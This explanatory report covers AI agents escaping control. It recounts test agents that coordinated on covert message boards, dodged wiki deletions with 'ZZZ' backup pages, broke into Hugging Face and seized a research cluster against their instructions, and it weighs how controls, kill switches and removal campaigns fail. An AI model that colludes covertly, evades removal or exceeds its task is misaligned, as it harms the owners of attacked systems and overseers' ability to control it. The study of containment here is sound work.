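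Some agents ended their own runs early, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for the others. This resembles Shulman's superorganism, but many of these agents believed they had already ruined their own chances by looking at a flag, so the sacrifice seemed small. Cooperation was also easier than it would be among the factory's agents, because a cheat works just as well after it is shared, while the factory's sites would have to divide a limited supply of copper.

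The attack subsided before anyone had identified its source. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July, when they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert that day prompted the company to begin stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the main model's weights.

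So people could stop these agents once they knew about them, but they took a long time to find out. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. One OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what it meant.

### What outlasted the agents

There is no report that any of these agents copied its own weights or started a successor on a computer of its own. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents and they found the board. The agents' notes remained for others to use. The agent that founded the July board gave its research file to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the group's work. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages too. In both cases, agents inherited what earlier agents had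 learned, but the earlier agents had not created them.

Agents also had a new board running by 8 July, after OpenAI accidentally erased an earlier one while rebuilding the software store following the outage. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites this to argue that any process that removes groups of agents will favour the most persistent and covert ones. The argument is plausible, but the example supports it poorly. Agents that OpenAI launched after the wipe built the new board, so it shows a tendency shared by many instances of one model rather than one group surviving while others died out.

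Training gives better evidence of something like selection. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes this behaviour began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. People chose the tasks and the rewards, so this is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. But nobody intended to breed agents that set up secret message boards or, in Pilgrim's market, agents that were bad at arithmetic.

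Agents can also leave each other resources. Anderson describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. An account can outlast the agent that created it, and if it held money, later agents could inherit that too.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

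Headlines called these agents "rogue", and several critics object to the word. Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist quoted by ABC News, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents hacking tools and run them for days without monitoring.

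OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. The company had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

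Even if training explains what the agents did, their instructions didn't authorise it, because they allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined in anyway. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI was also careless, which is partly good news for containment because the company can correct that. But other organisations will have equally capable models and may be no more careful.

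"Rogue" can also suggest more independence than these agents had. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened. The July agents ran commands on other companies' computers, but the model that produced those commands stayed on OpenAI's computers. If the agents had taken a working copy of the weights, stopping the test runs would not have been enough to stop them.

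### Malware that outlives its makers

Ordinary self-spreading malware, with no AI, has already escaped in this sense and competed for machines. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. It spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but computers were still vulnerable if their owners hadn't installed the update.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for new instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered those addresses before the worm's creators could. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250, but the group still kept them largely cut off from the infected machines.

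It could not clean the machines, though, because they belonged to millions of strangers. Six years later, long after Conficker's creators had abandoned it, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected. They could see no effect from the national centres that several governments had set up to help with the cleaning. No new versions had appeared since the creators gave up, so Conficker outlasted the response without evolving further, by surviving on computers that nobody was looking after.

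Mirai, which appeared in 2016, shows more competition. It infected cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords, and at its peak it held about 600,000 of them. It shut down rival malware on these devices and closed some of the routes that competitors could use to get in. At the end of September 2016, one of its makers published the code. Other people soon released their own variants, which competed for the same devices. In November, one of these variants knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The three original makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but other people kept writing new variants.

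Competition between variants did not protect the devices' owners, because a camera that lost one infection had usually gained another. Competition might not protect the factory either, since an agent that drives out a troublesome rival may keep the rival's computers.

People wrote all of these variants, and copies of Mirai did not alter their own code. But after a release, which variant ended up on a camera depended on which got there first and how well it kept the others out, and no person decided it. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to come from a particular source, so this population could evolve with programmers supplying the mutations. It falls between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario, because the programmers also decided which versions to build on.

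Containment depends heavily on where the variation comes from. If people write all the variants, arresting or deterring enough of those people slows the population's adaptation, and an abandoned worm stays the same while defences improve. An AI worm that revised its own instructions and passed the changes to its copies could keep adapting without its makers. Agents in laboratory tests have improved by inheriting one another's notes, but no known malware outside the laboratory keeps passing improvements from copy to copy this way.

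### The forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

The *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the better-known scenario *AI 2027*, contains a forecast that can now be compared with events. It has the first self-copying AIs emerging in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open model. Some people deploy the model carelessly, and others deliberately release it with instructions to replicate and some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 in the scenario, about 100,000 instances operate without human control. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% seek destruction.

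In the scenario, most of the money-making AIs spend their income on more computing power. Many still pay a share to the people who launched them, but they count as rogue because nobody can control them. In early 2027 a stronger model leaks and quickly replaces most of the existing population, which reaches about a million. This is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones than evolution within a lineage, because the newcomers come from a company's training run, not from the rogue AIs they displace.

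As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI copying and supporting itself beyond human control. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still treats AI self-replication as something that has not happened yet but may happen soon.

Other parts of the forecast were less plausible than its growth rate. If people had released 100 such AIs at the start of July, the population would have needed about ten doublings to reach 100,000 by mid-November, or one every two weeks. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm on household devices could double in days. But no AI yet seems able to carry out every step of copying itself over and over, including getting the money or stealing the computers for each new copy. The forecast was closer on other points. Agents gathered online in 2026 to share methods, and they attacked systems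 unrelated to their tasks.

### What silence can show

A lack of reports is weaker evidence because people often didn't notice such agents quickly in 2026. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which retells a Reuters investigation, describes how OpenAI's agents used a small German wiki for programmers as another message board and made more than 15,000 edits. In June the wiki's administrator began deleting the strange pages in alphabetical order. The agents responded by making backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ", so that the administrator would reach them last.

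The public learned about this only in September, after two researchers had searched the internet for traces of agents. OpenAI already knew but had not announced it. Volunteers then started looking for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts. Much of the activity was unconfirmed, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

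This shows that agents can be active on public websites for months before the public hears about it, though not that any were copying themselves. A small population of self-copying AIs could therefore exist unreported. If there were 20 copies and each had an independent 1% chance of being publicly identified, there would be an 82% chance that none had been.

A hundred thousand copies would be much harder to miss. Even if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being identified, we should expect about ten reports, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. This makes the scenario's figure very unlikely to be right, but the calculation assumes the chances are independent. They would not be if all the copies hid in the same way, or if the people who found them had a reason to keep quiet. In the scenario, for example, a cloud company works out that a powerful AI is renting its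 computers, and somebody there copies the weights and sells access to them instead of calling the authorities.

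## Why a spreading population is hard to remove

Suppose somebody does find such a population. The factory's agents have spread to rented computers in dozens of countries, and the owner, the police and most of the cloud companies want them gone. The owner can stop the AI at head office by switching off the computers there, but the agents elsewhere can keep running without head office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls shutdown a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known machines, but distinguishes stopping one component from stopping a process that several systems carry on together.

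A population can be shut down all at once only if all its members depend on something that somebody controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all. Copies that each run an open-weight model on a separate machine depend on almost nothing in common except electricity and, while they spread, the internet. People would have to find them machine by machine, and whether they contained the population would depend largely on how fast they did it.

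### Removal against regrowth

Population biologists compare the rate at which individuals appear with the rate at which they die. If a population of copies doubles every five days, each copy produces new ones at an average rate of

(log 2) / 5 ≈ 0.139 per day,

using the natural logarithm. People therefore have to remove about 14% of the population a day just to stop it growing. For a million copies, that is about 139,000 a day, and the average copy has to be gone about a week after it starts.

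A population that doubles every five days recovers quickly from a single large raid. Destroying 99.9% of a million copies leaves 1,000, which grow back to a million in 50 days. Destroying 99.99% delays the recovery by only another 17 days. Steady removal works better, but it takes months. If people remove copies at a rate of 20% a day while the rest keep doubling, a million copies shrink to the last one in about 225 days. If they stop after 100 days because the problem looks solved, about 2,200 copies remain, and these grow back to a million in only 44 days.

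The calculation assumes that the copies always have computers to spread to, which may make removal look harder than it is. It also assumes that the last thousand copies are as easy to find as the first thousand, which is probably too optimistic.

Stopping the copying without deleting the copies achieves even less. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes halting an incident, for example by cutting network connections, from eliminating the threat. If people restore the network before eliminating the copies, the copies can start spreading again. Some might lie dormant on ordinary devices and restart when the network returns. Gruetzemacher says replacing the network and computing hardware would give almost complete confidence that the copies were gone, but thinks people are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to existential.

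### The copies that are left

Removal also selects for copies that are harder to find. Suppose that 1% of the million copies are elusive, so people remove them at only 10% a day, compared with 20% for the rest. The number of ordinary copies then falls by about 6% a day, while the number of elusive ones grows by about 4%. The campaign seems to be working for seven weeks, while the total falls to about 115,000. By then most of the remaining copies are elusive, so the total starts to rise, and it passes a million again about 120 days after the start.

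This could happen without any copy changing or knowing that anyone was looking for it. Ofria's test for fast copying went wrong in a similar way. The owner could avoid some of this by measuring the growth of the copies that are hardest to find, though they are also the hardest to count.

### How a shrinking population escapes

Now suppose people do well and the population is shrinking everywhere. Its reproduction number, the average number of successors a copy leaves before somebody removes it, is 0.9. (With a five-day doubling time, removing about 15.4% a day would achieve this.) A thousand copies leave 900 successors, those leave 810, and so on. Before the population dies out, it produces

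1,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9,000

further copies. Each of them is a chance for something new to appear. If one in 10,000 is a variant with a reproduction number of 1.5, we should expect 0.9 such variants.

A variant can still die out by bad luck while it is rare. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance *x* that a variant's lineage dies out satisfies

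*x* = e^(−1.5(1 − *x*)),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.42. The other 58% of variants take hold. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − e^(−0.9 × 0.58) ≈ 41%.

So a campaign that was certain to succeed against the original copies has roughly a two in five chance of leaving a growing population behind.

Epidemiologists use such calculations for diseases that jump from animals to people. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, explain that a newly arrived pathogen is often poorly adapted to its new host and must evolve to avoid extinction. The 41% estimate is only as reliable as its inputs, and some of them affect it greatly.

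| What changes | Chance that a variant takes hold |
|---|---|
| nothing | 41% |
| people start when there are 10,000 copies | over 99% |
| the original copies have a reproduction number of 0.5 | 6% |
| the variant has a reproduction number of 1.1 | 15% |
| one copy in 1,000 is a variant | over 99% |
| escape takes two rare changes, and the first alone doesn't help | 0.05% |
| each copy faces the same risk of removal every day, so numbers of successors vary more | 26% |

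The number of changes an agent needs to defeat a defence matters most. In *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, Breban and Schneider (2024) analyse pathogens that are one mutation away from an epidemic strain and others that first pass through a long chain of mutations that don't affect how they spread. A defence that takes one lucky change to defeat is much weaker than one that takes two, provided the first change is useless by itself.

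Nobody knows how often an AI agent's successor would be a variant of this kind. One in 10,000 may be far too high if the copies are exact duplicates, and far too low if a language model is trying out ways to survive and recording what works. Agents can also change while they run. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* covers a similar process in disease, in which a mutant arises inside an infected host, who may then pass on the old type, the new type or both. The calculation also keeps the variant's reproduction number at 1.5 forever, but people would presumably notice the new growth and respond.

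Repeated releases make a successful variant more likely. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates a pathogen that is reintroduced from animals each time it dies out, until an adapted strain emerges. If each release of 1,000 copies has a 41% chance of producing a successful variant, five separate releases have a 93% chance of producing at least one. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves more generally that a population can break a collective limit even when every agent in it passes its own safety check.

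### Many owners and many countries

The discussion so far has treated people as a single actor, but the agents' computers belong to different companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of them. A company may also believe that it has shut down all its agents when some are still running. Others may hold it responsible for what those agents do, even though it no longer monitors them.

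National borders make removal harder. If 10% of a million copies are in countries that won't cooperate, removing every copy elsewhere still leaves 100,000, which become a million again in 17 days. A government may refuse to cooperate because it doubts the account it is given. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants played senior US national security officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible for the attack emerged as a key need in shaping an international response.

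A government that deleted every copy it had of a model could not easily prove it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), nobody has solved how to verify that a developer has deleted a model's weights. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Rival countries that were not convinced of the deletion would have a reason to keep their own copies.

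### Customers, accounts and contracts

People may also want the agents to keep running. The city still gets its water through the factory's pumps, and if officials spend two weeks deciding whether the city can manage without them, a population that doubles every five days grows sevenfold. Larger shutdowns do more harm. Gruetzemacher warns that cutting power could disable life-support equipment, and that large shutdowns could interrupt food and medical supplies. Officials know this, so they may wait until they are certain that such a shutdown is necessary. *The Closing Window* adds that as AI becomes part of the economy and daily life, what people would lose by restraining it becomes more obvious, even if the risk of not restraining it is greater.

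This kind of dependence protects useful agents more than useless ones. An agent that manages a hospital's supplies will probably outlast one that sends spam, even if both come from the same lineage and are copying themselves. The owner could reduce the problem by having replacements ready, since a city can more safely switch off the agents that run its pumps if it can run the pumps for a month without them.

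Resources can also outlast the agents that acquired them. If the owner deletes the foundry's agent, its cloud account may still be prepaid for a year, its suppliers may still deliver copper, and another agent may know the account's password. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a design in which every copy controls its own cryptocurrency wallet and keeps all its revenue, so freezing one wallet would stop only one copy. If the agents instead shared the factory's bank account, they would all lose their income when the bank closed it.

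### Smallpox and malaria

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus infected only humans, so it could not return from an animal population. Most infected people developed a recognisable rash, which let health workers find cases and vaccinate the people around them. The vaccine protected people for years, and the virus never evolved to evade it. Even so, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox in 1978, apparently because the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

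The campaign against malaria failed. WHO launched it in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT, and in 1969 abandoned the goal of worldwide eradication on a fixed timetable. Sri Lanka had come very close to eliminating the disease, with only 17 recorded cases in 1963. It then cut back its spraying and surveillance, and in 1969 it recorded more than half a million cases, which is about 15 doublings in six years. Mosquitoes in many countries had also evolved resistance to DDT. Malaria is also much harder to detect than smallpox, because people can carry the parasite without symptoms and one common species of the parasite can lie dormant in the liver for months.

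A population of AI copies could resemble either smallpox or malaria. A worm that slows down every computer it infects is a bit like smallpox, because its victims notice it, and fixing the flaw it exploits protects a computer much as a vaccine protects a person. An agent that quietly rents a computer and pays on time is more like malaria, because it doesn't rely on a flaw that a software update could fix.

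Stored weights are a problem in both cases. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, somebody can start it again after the last running copy is gone, just as a laboratory can release a virus. Permanently eliminating all copies of an open-weight model may therefore be impossible. People could still keep the reproduction number below one, so that each new outbreak remains small, but they would have to do so indefinitely, and Sri Lanka's experience suggests that funding for such work is hardest to maintain when the work is succeeding.

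### The last resorts

If ordinary removal fails, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), assesses options that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an AI so dangerous that massive collateral damage might be acceptable.

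| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | wrecked power and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | ordinary buildings may shield the computers |
| Shut down the internet | severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | there are too many alternative routes, and the copies survive |
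| Release "digital vermin", programs that spread and use up the rogue AI's computing power | the vermin may be hard to remove afterwards | a capable AI might defeat them |
| Release a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes copies | people might lose control of it too | keeping it under control may make it too weak |

Using nuclear explosions to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse is the least convincing option. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows would reduce the pulse inside it tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded too. The explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people would have destroyed their own means of fighting it.

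Shutting down the internet would be difficult because its designers built it to survive the loss of its parts. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A government could try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numbers that computers use as addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's main servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. A day after those servers were disabled, most attempts to look up a name would probably fail. But an AI could use the numbers directly, since the names exist mainly because people find them easier to remember. Shutting down the internet also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the removal without the internet.

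Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though they remain highly speculative. The digital vermin would need to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI, so they would be another evolving population that nobody could easily recall. An off switch would help with the cleanup, but the rogue AI might find it first.

These options look poor partly because of the conditions Vermeer set. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and concludes that governments that had planned together beforehand might have better options. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with local measures, moving on to regional network shutdowns if those fail, and cutting power across whole countries only to prevent something worse.

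### Why removal might succeed anyway

METR took the possibility of a large rogue population seriously in a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, but ranked it below other threats. A good general argument for that ranking is that agents running on scattered computers would have far less computing power than AI companies and governments. They would struggle to compete unless those companies slowed down or had lost control of their own AIs, and that loss of control would be a more urgent problem.

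METR has since looked for this problem in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering. OpenAI's experience in July is fairly consistent with these findings.

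METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding may already be out of date. The finding also applies only to agents inside companies, where the people trying to stop them own the computers.

Outside those companies, a shortage of hardware would slow the copies down. In a comment on the Rogue Replication variation on *AI 2027*, its author argues that models of roughly human ability are too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances. Suppose there are suitable computers for only *K* copies. In the simplest model with such a limit, a population of *N* copies grows by

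0.139 × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

a day. This is greatest when half the computers are taken. If *K* is one million, the population can never replace more than about 35,000 copies a day. People who could keep deleting 40,000 a day would eventually eliminate it, whereas a million copies with unlimited room to spread would replace 139,000 a day. The catch is that the 40,000 must include copies that become rarer and harder to find. A campaign that deletes 7% of the copies a day, whatever their number, would leave about half a million running.

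Money may be a tighter limit than hardware. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent must earn more than its running costs and save enough to pay for another copy. Suppose a copy has $100 a month left after paying for its computer and electricity, and starting another costs $2,000. It needs 20 months to reproduce, and removing about 3.5% of the population a month would be enough to stop growth. Cloud companies might remove that many just by closing accounts for unrelated reasons. Growth that slow would also give people years to improve their methods of removal, though a population that steals its computers would not be limited in this way.

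Defenders can use AI too. Vermeer notes that a hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to rely on computing power it could find on scattered devices. The hunter's extra computing power might make up for the restrictions that keep it under human control. It would help less if the copies' locations were unknown, because the hunter would still need permission, or a way in, to search other people's computers.

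Selection might work in people's favour. In the Rogue Replication scenario, removing every rogue AI would mean closing most data centres, so governments concentrate on the destructive AIs. If governments consistently remove harmful copies first, harmless ones leave more descendants, much as gentle dogs did. But this also favours copies whose harm goes unnoticed.

Finally, a population of rivals may waste much of what it has. The two copies that competed for $100 worth of electricity lost half its value by competing. Ten copies would each spend $9 to get $10 worth, leaving only a tenth of the value for anything else, including making more copies. Rivals may also disable one another or report one another to the authorities. But Anthropic's newest models usually reached a truce once they understood their situation, and a campaign to delete all rival agents would give them a strong reason to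 reach one too. If they fight instead, the winner may take over the loser's computer, as Mirai's variants did.

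## Proposals for keeping reproduction under human control

Removing a population that has already spread is slow and may never be complete, so several researchers would rather stop one from forming. The strictest proposal is from Müller's group, which wants AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks the danger is further off, but agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

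The group asks for complete control because it expects imperfect control to favour the copies that are best at escaping. But no government or company fully controls what people run on their own computers, so in practice only partial controls are available. These may be good enough if unauthorised copies are rare and seldom leave successors. Even then, as Cadotte shows, unauthorised copies can accumulate if a growing authorised population keeps producing them.

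### One place to reproduce

Eiben and colleagues propose a reproduction centre for robots, the only place with the printers and assembly arms to make new ones. Its staff could count the robots, test each one before release and stop all reproduction with one switch. They could also inspect a robot's digital plan and delete it before anyone builds the body.

A centre can also limit how many robots it builds per day, which prevents exponential growth. If robots that reproduced freely doubled in number every month, one robot would become 4,096 after a year and nearly 17 million after two. A centre that builds two a day adds 730 a year.

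Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to find ways around such controls, so people would have to keep adjusting them. They think it very unlikely that robots would learn to reproduce elsewhere, but would guard against it by controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data about what they do, so each should carry a recorder like the ones in aircraft. Staff might also grow fond of robots with big eyes or appealing sounds, give them extra energy and hesitate to use the switch, and those features would then spread. Some people may come to see the robots as a form of life, and shutting them down as killing.

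Closed AI models already have something like a reproduction centre, because new instances normally start only on computers that the developer or its partners run. This let OpenAI stop its agents in July once it knew what they were doing. An open-weight model has no such centre, since anyone with a suitable computer can start another copy.

### Designs that cannot evolve

People who worried about tiny self-copying machines proposed a different approach, building replicators that can copy themselves but can't change. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) traces the worry to the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 1986 described how such machines might turn the Earth into a swarming mass, or "gray goo". In 1999, before some critics called for a moratorium, Drexler and others met in California to draft safety rules, which became the Foresight Institute's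 *Foresight Guidelines*.

One proposed rule is that a self-replicating machine should encrypt its building plan. Without encryption, a small copying error could cause von Neumann's machine to pass on a drill that was 2 centimetres too long. With a suitable cipher, the same error would turn the whole plan into nonsense and end that line of machines, so natural selection would have no slightly different machines to act on.

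The weakness is that the machine needs the key to read its own plan, so an AI that can use the key could decrypt the plan, edit it and encrypt it again. The guidelines also suggest machines that can't copy themselves without instructions broadcast from outside. People could then stop the copying by switching off the transmitter, unless somebody else had built another.

A third option is to make machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that whoever supplies it controls their reproduction. Self-building factories already depend on microchips in this way, though not by design. This control fails once the machines find another supplier or a substitute.

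In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) cites a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Specialised machines fixed in a factory could do the work, and a machine removed from it would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket". Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls.

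### Kill switches in living cells

Nobody has built the nanomachines, so these designs are untested. The closest thing to a test comes from engineered microbes, which biologists often give a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the cell under chosen conditions.

Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, built kill switches into a gut bacterium that people take as a probiotic. Adding a certain chemical made each cell produce an enzyme called Cas9 and guide molecules that directed it to cut the cell's own DNA. The best early versions left between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive after an hour and a half. An hour later more cells were alive, apparently because those with broken switches had started to multiply. Most of the survivors they sequenced had mutations in the part of the switch that makes Cas9.

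The researchers added backup copies of the parts. If four copies of a part each failed independently in one cell in 10,000, all four would fail in only one cell in 10¹⁶. But giving the bacteria four copies of the Cas9 part in their chromosome reduced survival only about tenfold from the original design, because the guides became the part that failed most often. After the researchers also backed up the guides, fewer than one cell in 100 million survived, meeting the limit recommended by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A later version still killed efficiently after 28 days and 224 generations of growth.

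That is an impressive result, but at the NIH limit of one survivor per 100 million cells, a population of ten billion would still have 100 survivors. At eight generations a day, the pace of that experiment, they could grow back to ten billion in a little over three days.

Bacteria can also lose a kill switch before anyone uses it. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the toxic genes are slightly active even when the switch is off, which harms the cell. Mutants without a working switch therefore grow better and take over the population.

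*Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (Bisson, 2025) discusses experiments with yeast designed to die when it runs out of camphor. Some cells escaped even though they had several copies of the kill switch. In several of these cells, one copy seems to have mutated, and the cell's own machinery then copied the broken version over the working ones. Bisson doubts that anyone can guarantee an escape rate of zero. Making microbes depend on a rare nutrient can also fail to contain them, because they can still grow wherever nutrients are plentiful.

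### What exact copying changes

Software avoids much of this. A computer can check every copy of an agent against the original, so random errors won't remove a kill switch from the agent's code. An unused switch also uses almost no computing resources, so copies without one have little advantage until somebody activates the switch.

But an agent can leave the switch behind in a way that a bacterium can't. If the foundry agent builds a successor from an open-weight model and new code, the successor lacks the switch even though nothing has mutated. Suppose one agent in 1,000 lacks a switch. When the owner uses the switch, the other 999 stop and this one keeps its computer. Exact copying then works against the owner, because every copy of the remaining agent also lacks the switch.

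Digital signatures would help protect agents against both deliberate and accidental changes. A person uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the agent's files, and computers run only agents whose files match their signatures. An AI that edits a file can calculate a new checksum for it, but it can't produce a new signature without the secret key. An encrypted plan doesn't protect against deliberate changes if the machine holds the key.

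Signatures only work on computers that check them, though. A useful agent also changes its notes all the time, and it becomes very slow if a person has to sign every change. But if notes don't need a signature, agents can still use them to pass on new traits, including advice on which computers don't check signatures.

### Money, chips and electricity

The owner could instead limit the resources agents can use to reproduce. The simplest version is a spending limit, which a bank or cloud company can enforce. The limit has to cover the whole lineage. If each new agent gets its own limit of $1,000 a month, a lineage that doubles in size also doubles its budget. If the lineage shares one limit of $20,000 a month and each agent costs $500 a month to run, the lineage can't exceed 40 agents unless some of them earn money that the bank doesn't know about.

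Cloud companies could also verify the identity of customers who rent their computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they do this for foreign customers. Black and colleagues found that such checks were among the hardest obstacles for language models. However, an agent could use its owner's existing account or pay a person to open one.

Chips could be traceable too. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip responds to a server within four thousandths of a second, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Delaying the response could make the chip seem further away, but it can't seem closer than it is. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, called for location checks on exported AI chips. A chip's location doesn't reveal what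 it is running, however, and the checks would miss old chips and the cheap television boxes that Zhou and Freeman used.

Electricity and payment contracts could expire unless a person renews them, say every month. The agents would then stop if everyone forgot about them. This would work well for rented computers but poorly for the pump factory, which has its own solar farm and batteries. Somebody would have to install and guard a switch there that the AI can't operate.

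### Could the AI own the factory?

All of these controls assume that someone other than the AI owns the assets. They would be weaker if the AI, or a company it ran, owned the assets.

| Control | If the AI owned the assets | If a company run by the AI owned them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | the bank would take its orders from the AI | the AI could raise the limit as manager |
| Identity check | there might be no person to hold responsible | the check would find a properly registered company |
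| Traceable chips | authorities would find the chip, but its owner could refuse to switch it off | the company could sell the chips to another company that the AI runs |
| Revocable power and payments | cutting them off might require a court order | another company could take over the contract |

Current law is fairly clear that an AI can't own property in its own name. In 2025 a US federal appeals court held that a machine can't be an author under copyright law, partly because an author must be able to own property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU did not adopt the idea into law.

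Companies are a bigger loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might let a person set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Their answer may not matter much, because an AI could get nearly the same result by paying somebody to remain the official owner and sign whatever it sends. Since the legal owner would still be human, a rule against AI ownership needs a second rule about control, such as requiring a named person to approve large purchases and be liable for them.

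### Measuring evolvability

Applying all these controls to every chatbot would be excessive, so regulators need some way to decide which systems are worth the trouble. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- the system can start new instances by itself;
- prompts, memories, code or other traits persist from one instance to the next;
- something changes those traits, such as rewriting or further training;
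- some variants do better than others, for instance by earning more or evading removal;
- the system can act on the world, through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing what each version inherited and from where. This applies the advice of Müller's group to treat model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh would also set conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves unsupervised, people would be able to revoke any variant, and each system would have to pass shutdown tests chosen in advance.

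The factory has all five properties. An ordinary coding assistant that starts sub-agents, saves notes and competes for customers arguably has them too. In their letter, Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but don't specify what level of each property would be too high.

Animal breeders have a formula that could help. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is roughly

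*R* = *h*² × *S*,

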